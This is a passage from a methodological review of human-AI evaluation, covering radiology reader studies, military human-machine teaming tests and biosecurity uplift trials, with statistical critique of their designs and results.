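σ²(reader) is how much the true gain varies between readers, σ²(case) is how much it varies between cases, and σ²(rest) covers everything else. The formula has the same structure as the error terms in generalizability theory. If the three variances are 24, 400 and 1,000, four readers and 100 cases give an error variance of 6 + 4 + 2.5 = 12.5, or a standard error of about 3.5 points. Doubling the readers lowers the standard error to 2.9, and doubling the cases lowers it to 3.0. With only four readers, even unlimited cases would leave it at about 2.4.

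The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for both kinds of variation, and for uncertainty about the correct answers where that matters. It also recommends reporting results separately for anything that changes the software's effect, such as lesion size. Reader experience can matter as much. In *Assessing Detection Accuracy of Computerized Sonographic Features and Computer-Assisted Reading Performance*, 18 readers judged thyroid ultrasound images with and without software. The junior readers improved most, though the senior readers still got the best results.

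Accuracy can also change because readers become more willing to flag something. A radiologist who calls twice as many scans suspicious will find more tumours and raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. To detect this, researchers ask readers to rate how suspicious each case looks. They calculate the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one (counting ties as half). This number is the area under the ROC curve, a graph of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The FDA recommends including a measure based on this curve in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it.

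A reader study of only one product still has the weakness that Brennan calls "the problem of one". It can show that some readers gain more than others from that product, but not whether the same readers would also gain more from a competitor's.

### When accurate software helped less than expected

The two tests can give very different results, as they did for a dental product that looks for dark areas around the tips of tooth roots on X-rays. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that summarised the FDA filing, the software alone flagged 88% of the X-rays with such an area and had a specificity of 82.2%. Readers then interpreted 379 X-rays with and without the software. The share of individual dark areas they found was 16.2 percentage points higher with it (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 19.4).

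But another measure, probably specificity, fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. If it was specificity, readers with the software raised about 71 more false alarms per 1,000 normal X-rays, and did worse than either the readers alone (83.2%) or the software alone (82.2%). One explanation is that readers kept their own false alarms and added some of the software's. If they had flagged every X-ray that either they or the software flagged, and their errors were unrelated, specificity would have fallen further, to about 68% (0.832 × 0.822). So if this explanation is right, readers rejected some of the software's false alarms and accepted others. The two standalone figures aren't enough to predict how many a reader will accept.

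Whether the product is worth using depends on how bad a missed infection is compared with an unnecessary check. About half of the X-rays in the reader study had a dark area. The FDA allows manufacturers to include extra abnormal cases because readers might otherwise have to look at thousands of normal images, but warns that this can change how readers perform. Readers who expect to find something may look harder than they would in an ordinary clinic.

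A test with collected images can also miss practical problems. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the social and environmental causes only by visiting the clinics, and a reader study in an office might have missed them.

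### The crew as part of the system

The US Department of Defense has traditionally tested equipment in two stages. Developmental tests come first, while engineers are still working on the technology. Operational tests come later and measure whether military users can carry out their missions with the equipment. A radar that detects every aircraft may fail an operational test if its alerts overwhelm the crew.

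Testers therefore count the crew as part of what they are testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out operational testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, refers to "the DoD system (including the human)". Testers must also evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive, so the department may respond to a failure by rewriting the handbook instead of changing the software.

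The choice of crew affects the result. The manufacturer's engineers would probably make a system look better than it will be in service, while people with no training would make it look worse. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users and a representative environment when operational tests cover cybersecurity. Such a test may also include maintainers, the help desk and training. A medical reader study similarly recruits typical clinicians and teaches them to use the software before the test.

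Even representative crews differ, so testers can make the crew a factor in the design. Suppose four crews are available to compare an old system with a new one, and the crews' true average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If two crews use the old system and two use the new one, differences between crews alone give the comparison a standard error of 10 points, however many missions they fly. If every crew uses both systems, differences in general skill cancel out, leaving only noise and any difference in how much each crew gains from the new system. Half the crews should start with each system, so that practice doesn't favour whichever comes second.

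### Measuring the operator, the machine and the team

A crew can hide a machine's faults. Suppose a drone searching a collapsed building misses a survivor and a medic happens to hear them. The rescue succeeds, but the drone may miss the next survivor when nobody is close enough to hear. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, argue that mission outcomes alone can't reveal such weaknesses. Their briefing, for the Pentagon's operational test office, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. They sort possible measures by what each member can do, how the members work together, and what they achieve:

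| | Operator | Machine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training, knowledge of the mission | Sensors, programmed knowledge of the mission | Clear roles, flow of information |
| Interaction | Attention, workload, trust | Monitoring of threats, use of computing resources | Shared awareness, handing over work |
| Performance | Good and timely decisions | Error rate, response time | Success or failure, speed |

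These measures can help explain a bad result. A simpler display may help if the mission failed while the operator's workload was very high, but not if the drone's sensors missed the target. However, both problems often occur together, and measuring them doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, testers have to change one of them, for example by giving the simpler display to randomly chosen crews.

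Wojton and colleagues also claim that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. That is too strong as a general rule, since solo scores partly predicted joint results in *ChatBench*. But *ChatBench* participants were answering exam questions, and a mission with several people and machines can produce more unexpected results.

The National Academies add that uncertainty in human-AI teams comes mainly from human behaviour, the environment, and the AI's blind spots. Testers may learn little about any of these from a test in good weather with a rested crew. They can instead create conditions that the AI handles badly and measure how long the operator takes to notice and regain control.

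The AI can also change how the operator behaves during the test. The National Academies cite an experiment by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI team member was less forthcoming with information than human members were. Over time, the people on its team became less forthcoming too, and coordination suffered. Measuring the operators separately would have shown poor communication, even though the AI apparently caused it. Comparing how the same people communicate with a human teammate and with the AI is a better way to assign responsibility.

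Software updates make the two-stage process harder to maintain, because a system may behave differently after an update than it did in its operational test. The National Academies call for testing with users before each update, particularly if the update changes what the system displays or how it behaves. They also want test facilities where researchers can swap one algorithm for another, which would make it much easier to test the same crews with several systems.

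The current manual for operational testing allows testers to evaluate the AI model by itself and requires them to evaluate it within the complete system, including its interaction with users. Testers must consider how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether users notice and respond when it does something unexpected. The manual also requires a test dataset that the developers never see.

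The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage of testing, and another of the department's guidebooks (2025) covers the same stage for autonomous systems.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. It called the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers spent about two weeks building tools for the officers, who then tried the tools in simulated battles.

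*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the design of the first test. Battle managers completed a combat scenario without machine assistance, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools. An Air Force colonel reported that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools. He also said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions.

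The same people apparently worked under both conditions, which is a strength, but they worked without the tools first, so practice with the scenarios may account for some of the improvement. The later scenarios may also have been easier. The operators had helped the developers refine the tools during the sprint, so they may have understood the tools better than other battle managers would. Practice alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it's impossible to tell from this design how much of the gain came from the software.

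A balanced order would have been easy to arrange. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), half of the drone operators completed two scenarios with an AI adviser and then two without it, while the other half did the reverse. Operators thought they could manage 7.54 drones on average with the adviser and 6.83 without it. These figures are only opinions, but the difference between them can't be the result of everyone having used the adviser last.

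In the second DASH experiment, seven development teams built tools for choosing a weapon to use against a target. According to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (a newer name for the Department of Defense), final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, and researchers collected data on workload and teamwork. Yet the published results are mostly about the software. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. No officer could read them all, so the count is little evidence of how well the officers chose.

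The third experiment was about planning a course of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. Software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% were viable with the best tools. This compares the best software with typical people and leaves out the score for an officer and software working together. One officer described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. If an officer needs ten minutes to finish such a plan, the pair takes at least ten minutes, however fast the software is.

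The Air Force may have measured the pairs more carefully than these official announcements of early results suggest. The published figures from the third experiment are good evidence that the software can generate plans quickly, but weak evidence of how much better officers plan with it.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

An evaluator can use much of this practice with chatbots. Each person can work with and without the model, in a balanced order, on cases the developers have not seen. In the analysis, the evaluator can treat both people and cases as samples. Training participants first and recording workload, trust and errors would also help explain an unexpected result.

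The fixed input of a reader study doesn't carry over to tests of people using chatbots. A scan is the same whether a trainee or a professor reads it, and a given version of the detection software normally puts the same marks on it, so the software's standalone test measures the same output that readers will see. A chatbot's output depends on the operator, who decides what to ask, what to leave out and when to stop. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models named a relevant condition less often in conversation with the public than when they had the full scenario, so some participants never saw the answers counted in the model-alone score.

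Two people who discuss the same case with the same model in an open conversation can get different advice. This probably increases both the variation between readers and the noise in the variance formula for reader studies, so a chatbot study would need more people than a study of detection software to be equally precise. It would also need to save the conversations, because researchers couldn't tell from the case alone what the model told each person.

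A washout is also less useful. A radiologist may forget one chest X-ray among hundreds within a month, but a programmer who spent two hours fixing a bug will probably remember the solution. Researchers then need new tasks of similar difficulty for the second session. The supplier may also update the model during the four weeks, and participants who use the AI in the second session will then be using a different product.

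Detection software also has a stated intended use, which Petrick and colleagues explain helps determine what evidence the FDA needs. A test of software that finds lung nodules needs lung scans and the clinicians who normally read them. A general-purpose chatbot may help a nurse write a letter and a student debug a program, so no single set of readers and cases can represent all its uses.

A hospital can avoid this problem by choosing one use, such as helping junior doctors diagnose patients in its emergency department, and running a reader study of that use. A safety evaluator can't narrow the question so easily, because people who misuse a model won't keep to an intended use. Military testers don't yet have a standard answer either. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, and the Department of Defense says it will update the manual when testing procedures for such systems mature.

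## Biology trials and the meaning of a null result

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone without training make a dangerous virus. Written exams used to offer some reassurance because experts outscored models. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

An exam can't show whether a novice with the same model could do the work in a laboratory, so researchers also run uplift trials.

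Most people hope such a trial will produce a null result, meaning no reliable difference between the groups, so it is easy to read too much into one. If participants used the model poorly, a developer may decide the model is harmless and relax its safeguards, although users could later learn to get much more out of it. In the post for METR, one of the people who ran the largest trial acknowledges that many participants may be slow to learn how best to use AI.

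### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported it. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of biology experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, including those later assigned to work without them.

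The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The 76 in the internet group had search engines, videos and textbooks. The researchers blocked that group's access to every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

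| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

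The results for individual tasks also depend on each other. Participants could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells successfully, and more of the model group got that far. Among those who did, about 26% of the model group and 21% of the internet group produced the virus. Much of the apparent gain in virus production may therefore have come from the model group's greater success at growing cells.

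Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group in which more people get started will tend to stay ahead for several steps. In a separate analysis of each task, the estimated probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

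### How large an effect the trial could have missed

People in the model group completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as those in the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a regression that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. The estimated uplift on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

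The same regression estimates an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which Active Site rounds in its public summary. The estimate is above 1 even though fewer people in the model group finished the sequence, because the regression also uses results from tasks where that group did better. Combining tasks this way is reasonable if models help by similar amounts on each, but the DNA assembly results suggest that they may not. Someone making a virus has to succeed at every stage, so an average gain per task can overstate the danger if one stage remains a bottleneck.

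The researchers had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to about 12% completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

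The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a doubling. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

### What the records show about elicitation

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website. But individual use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

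About 40% apparently never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or equipment may be the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. The METR post gives this as an example of people not making full use of the models. However, the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's systems because the records from Claude did not include uploaded files, so some of the 40% may have sent photographs to Claude.

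Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and whether they managed to grow cells. They suggest that using a model well takes more skill than participants had learned from four hours of training and their own practice. The evidence for this is thin. People whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking them. The amount of text is also a poor measure of skill at using AI, since one well-chosen question can replace many vague ones.

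The benefit of having a model did not clearly depend on previous experience with language models or biology. These estimates are imprecise, and most participants were beginners in biology, so domain skill varied little. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. People who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully.

The transcripts are more useful for explaining the result. Participants had little difficulty getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For DNA assembly, the models gave incorrect genetic sequences, which caused problems, and often recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

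These mistakes could be the fault of the models or of the prompts. Choosing materials doesn't require a laboratory, so a skilled user could check which by giving the same models the same goals and list of materials. If the models then chose correctly, the participants had failed to elicit an ability the models had. If the models still chose wrongly, training people to write better prompts would probably not have helped much with this step.

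### What hands-on skill adds

A model can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but a person has to handle tiny volumes accurately, avoid touching the wrong surface, and notice when the cells look unhealthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches such skills better than text. Votes for models were split among several products, so YouTube may not have beaten all of them combined.

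The results for the separate tasks don't fit very well with the idea that the whole null result arose because the models had the knowledge but the novices lacked the manual skill. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique, yet the model group had its largest lead there. Assembling DNA requires a lot of planning on a computer as well as manual work, and the model group had no lead on that task.

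The researchers had expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Growing cells was about as hard as expected, but the tasks that combined bench work with choosing the right materials were much harder than expected.

Poor manual skill can also make it harder to judge a model's advice. When a novice's cells die, the instructions may have been wrong or the novice may have made a mistake in following them, and the dead cells look the same either way. An experienced biologist could often tell which had happened and ask the model a better question.

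### Novices answering questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, got a very different result with models from about the same time. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods to programming problems, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets.

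The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

Of the study's 57 participants, 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did a single programming task each. The other ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the questions in the remaining six sets, alternating between working with and without models. The results for those six sets therefore depend on how these ten people work, and another ten might have gained considerably more or less from the models.

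The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so their results may be better than those of people who are new to both biology and AI.

For four of the sets, the team had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of them, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question and the experts only 15 to 30 minutes, which may account for part of the novices' lead. Nobody tested the experts with the same models.

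The scores of models working alone show where the novices were losing something:

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

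The models alone clearly beat the assisted novices on molecular biology and LAB-Bench. On the pathogen test, the novices matched the average model. Humanity's Last Exam is the only set in the table where the novices were clearly ahead, but that result is fragile because the set had 18 questions with one participant on each, and the lead over the best model was about one question. A few participants had also found questions from the public task sets online, so the team stopped collecting data on this exam early.

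The models tested alone answered a plain prompt, while participants could search the web and ask an AI tool to write research reports, so some of the novices' advantage on Humanity's Last Exam may have come from searching.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team had given everyone the most important research paper, so people without a model had less to search for. The assisted novices also beat the average model on this task. But that average is a poor measure of what the models could do, because two of the four refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for them, and in one part the markers judged the models on three criteria that were missing from the novices' instructions.

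Novices could have matched the models on molecular biology by copying a good model's answers, but many were unwilling to rely on those answers. According to an automated analysis of what participants wrote, 83% of those with models tried to check the models' output at some point, and about half were unsure what to conclude when models gave different answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

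Deferring more to the models would have worked less well in the laboratory trial, where they often gave wrong genetic sequences. A novice also can't tell which of several models is best, because only an evaluator with the correct answers can do that. Participants who copied a model's answers therefore could not have been sure of matching the best model, which is the standard this comparison sets.

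### A pilot study at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller test of bench work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. The procedure took about three days, and each person could try it twice.

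On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three of five for the group without the model, but its own counts add up to two.

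Staff helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. This kept people moving through the procedure, which was useful for a pilot study, but it means the results partly reflect the staff's proficiency as operators. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that the help makes it unclear how hard the task would have been for novices alone.

Their observations are more informative than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could work with video and speech, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later version seemed to avoid this mistake, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. A model can be accurate about a procedure in general and still give poor instructions for the specific machine a user has.

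Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room to detect uplift. The Active Site trial shows the risk of this approach, since almost nobody in either the internet group or the model group completed the core sequence. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest letting people who fail one stage start the next one anyway, which would reduce this problem because every participant would provide evidence about every stage.

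### The developers' own trials

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes trials that tested whether a model helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. After these and other tests, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 provides enough uplift to require stricter safeguards under its policy, so it released the model with those safeguards.

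Requiring a company to show that a large uplift is unlikely handles null results better than waiting for proof of danger, because it gives the company a reason to run bigger trials. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, and a trial that small will miss most real effects. A company that added safeguards only after a statistically significant result could avoid adding them by running small trials.

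Anthropic also ran a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it lists two biology uplift trials, one about a virology procedure and one about a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's risk evaluations, gives some of the results. In the virology trial, people made an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete procedure.

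People who used Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people who used the older Opus 4.5. If different groups used the models in separate trials, both this difference and the lower figure for Mythos Preview may reflect the people or chance as much as the models.

According to the same summary, Mythos Preview scored 57.4% alone on the Virology Capabilities Test and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 27.7% on that test using mid-2025 models. The newer models might raise novices' scores a lot, or novices might still fail to get much of what the models know from them. A new trial would have to test this, because we can't predict from the old one how much of the models' improvement would reach the user.

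### Comparing the studies

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly students | 57 novices, 10 of whom answered most of the questions | 10 laboratory employees new to bench work |
| Task | Five laboratory tasks | Eight sets of questions and programming tasks | One laboratory procedure |
| Time | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours a task | About three days, with two attempts |
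| Models | Several from three companies, mid-2025 | Several from three companies, mid-2025 | OpenAI's o1 |
| Without models | 6.6% completed the core sequence | About 5% accuracy | 1 of 5 on the first attempt |
| With models | 5.2% completed the core sequence | Just over 17% accuracy | 3 of 5 on the first attempt |

The two larger studies cannot show by themselves that models help novices to know things but not to do them, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Participants in one had to finish a sequence of tasks over two months, while those in the other got credit for each question. The two groups also differed in how much they knew about AI. To isolate the effect of bench work, a researcher could have the same novices write a plan for a laboratory task and then carry it out, and score both.

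The best evidence of what the models can do is their scores when tested alone, which were 49.2% on the molecular biology questions and 60.5% on the LAB-Bench questions. These scores are a minimum, because they came from a plain prompt and better elicitation might have raised them. The laboratory trial provides no such minimum for assembling DNA, because nobody checked whether a skilled user could have got correct answers from the same models.

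The internet group in the Active Site trial provides the best evidence about novices themselves. More than half learned to grow cells in eight weeks from ordinary online sources, but very few could complete the core sequence. According to the METR post, experts had disagreed widely about this baseline. The baseline should go out of date more slowly than the uplift figure because it doesn't depend on any particular model.

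The laboratory trial suggests that models give a modest gain to novices who have had a few hours of AI training. The computer-based study shows a much larger gain on written problems, though mainly for ten people. The Los Alamos study shows that such tests are feasible, but only five people in it had a model, which is too few to support an estimate.

### Typical users and skilled attackers

None of these trials tested people with extensive training in getting help from a model. An attacker might have months to practise and could copy other people's methods. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because users will become more skilled and partly because developers will build better tools around the models.

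The average user may also matter less than a small number of skilled ones. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 980 of them each have a 0.1% chance of success. The other 20 have become very good at using models and each have a 10% chance. On average, about one of the 980 and two of the 20 would succeed. The skilled users are 2% of the total but would account for about two-thirds of the successes. A trial that recruited participants at random from all 1,000 would include very few skilled users.

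Testing trained operators makes a null result more informative. If people who have practised with a model for weeks still can't complete a task with it, novices probably can't either. A null result from novices doesn't show that skilled users would also fail. Even with trained operators, the result is only an estimate of the upper limit, since a larger group or later tools might do better.

The objection is that such a trial overstates what a typical novice could do. If 40% of trained operators complete a task, a developer who assumes every user is as likely to succeed may impose restrictions that obstruct ordinary biological research. The developer would also misjudge how many people the model has made dangerous. Novices are a concern largely because they far outnumber people with laboratory skills.

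Trained operators might also succeed without the model. Suppose that 40% of them complete the task with it and 35% without it. The model then accounts for only 5 percentage points of the 40% success rate. A trial of trained operators therefore needs its own control group with the same training and no model. The training should use harmless tasks outside biology, so that it improves participants' skill at using AI without teaching them virology.

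Trials with experienced biologists test a different danger, that a model could help people who already have most of the skills. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up people with expertise. Trials with experts are also harder to run because, according to the METR post, experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

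An evaluator with a limited budget could start with novices thoroughly trained in using AI. If they gain little, and the trial is large enough to rule out a substantial effect, a trial of untrained novices is less urgent. If they gain a lot, the evaluator needs that second trial to find out how much training the danger depends on. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post, but most of such a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. Adding a group of trained operators would cost more, because the evaluator would have to recruit and teach them.

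## What practitioners report and what reporting standards ask for

Like the Active Site team, other researchers have found that people differ in how well they use AI. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running a human uplift study. The interviews covered 16 studies, including three that nobody expected to publish because of commercial or security concerns. Six of the 16 were mainly about biology, and seven involved some attempt to estimate worst-case misuse.

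The studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial that splits 110 people equally into two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.53 standard deviations or larger.

The interviews record the opinions of a small group of experts. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and about a third agreed to take part. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more. Ten had worked on just one uplift study. RAND, the research organisation that led the project, also published the study as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), and notes that such papers may not have had formal peer review. The later interviews raised few new problems, so the list of problems is probably fairly complete for researchers like these.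 But interviews can't show how often a problem occurs or how much it changes a result.

### Uneven skill, changing models and expectations

The practitioner from the AI company expected a complete novice to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about AI. That is plausible, though in its first trial METR found no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours of using Cursor.

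A practitioner at an independent research institution complained that studies conflate how people use AI now with how they would use it after years of practice, and wanted studies to separate the two questions and make clear which one their results address. Repeating a trial later doesn't separate them cleanly because, as a third practitioner pointed out, the same people would be more familiar with language models after six months, and the world would have changed in other ways too.

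Models can also change during a trial. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests, although its name was the same. The team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and rated only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in other trials.

Suppose a model adds 20 points to participants' scores before an update but only 5 afterwards, because it now refuses more often. If half the sessions take place before the update, the average uplift will be 12.5 points, which describes neither version. The comparison with the control group is still fair if the update reaches everyone at the same time. But if the researchers test experienced users before the update and beginners after it, the beginners will appear to gain less from AI even if skill makes no difference.

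Expectations are harder to control, because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who expects AI to help may try harder or persist longer. People in the control group may get discouraged because they don't have AI, which inflates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove they don't need it, which reduces the measured uplift. Researchers can hide who was in which group from the people marking the work, but this doesn't change how participants behave. It is easier to hide which of two models someone has, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators.

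Whether expectations are a problem depends on the purpose of the trial. A hospital's doctors will also have expectations about AI in the clinic, so the effect of those expectations is part of what the hospital wants to measure. But expectations distort the results if the trial is meant to measure what a model can do.

### Screening and stratifying

The practitioners suggested several ways to deal with uneven skill at using AI. The simplest is to measure it during recruitment and admit only people at the skill level being studied.

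Researchers often rely on people's own reports of how often they use AI. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) admitted only people who reported using an AI assistant at least once a month. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 91 of the 180 participants used generative AI daily, 56 weekly, 26 monthly and 7 rarely. Frequency of use is weak evidence of skill, since someone can write poor prompts every day. In *CollabSkill*, practical experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation in workers' ranks. In *Is That Clear?*, 143 people also said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when working with AI, though people may overstate such habits.

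A short practical test, such as one with errors planted in the model's advice, would be better. But selecting the top scorers also selects people who were lucky on the day. If the top fifth average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and only 60% of the variance in scores reflects real differences in skill, they will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on a second test. The researchers should retest the people they admit before describing how skilled those people are.

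Stratified randomisation keeps everyone in the trial. Researchers measure skill first, sort people into levels, and then randomly assign half of each level to use the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying by both AI literacy and domain expertise.

Stratifying by skill at using AI may improve the overall estimate only slightly. Suppose half of 110 participants are skilled at using AI, and they score 20 points higher than the others with a model but no higher without it. Under simple random assignment, an uneven split of skilled people between the two arms would typically move the estimated uplift by about 1 point. If scores within each skill level have a standard deviation of 20 points, all chance variation, including the uneven split, would typically move the estimate by nearly 4 points, so balancing skill across the arms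 would remove only a small part of the noise.

Stratifying random assignment by skill is useful for comparing skill levels because it guarantees people of each level in both groups. Few trials, however, are large enough to make that comparison well. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, which takes about 330 to 590 people at 80% power. Testing whether uplift depends on skill means testing an interaction, which by the guidelines' rule needs about four times as many people, or roughly 1,300 to 2,400. Only three of the 16 studies in the interviews had more than 1,000 participants.

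### Training changes the question

Some researchers give all participants an introductory course in using AI. This makes participants more alike and reduces noise, but it also changes what the trial measures.

Suppose a model adds 5 points to the scores of typical users and 15 to those of people who have taken a course, and that the course also reduces the standard deviation of scores from 20 to 15. With 55 people in each group, using trained participants reduces the standard error of the uplift from 3.8 points to 2.9. The estimate is more precise, but it measures the gain for trained people. Quoting it as the gain for typical users would overstate their gain by 10 points, and the narrower confidence interval would make the wrong figure more convincing.

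Training can also change how people rate their own skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training later averaged 55.22 on a self-reported measure of AI literacy, against 51.44 in the control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Because these are self-reports, the participants may not have become any better at using AI. A questionnaire given after a course therefore can't replace one given before it.

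Training participants makes them more like skilled users, which helps if those are the users the evaluator cares about, though a few hours of instruction is a poor substitute for years of practice. An evaluator who needs to know about both typical and trained users should randomly choose which participants get the training.

### Adjusting for AI use

Researchers can also adjust for skill in the analysis. This is safe if they measured skill before random assignment, and it can make the estimate more precise. Adjusting for how people used the AI during the trial can bias the estimate, because that use depends partly on how the task was going.

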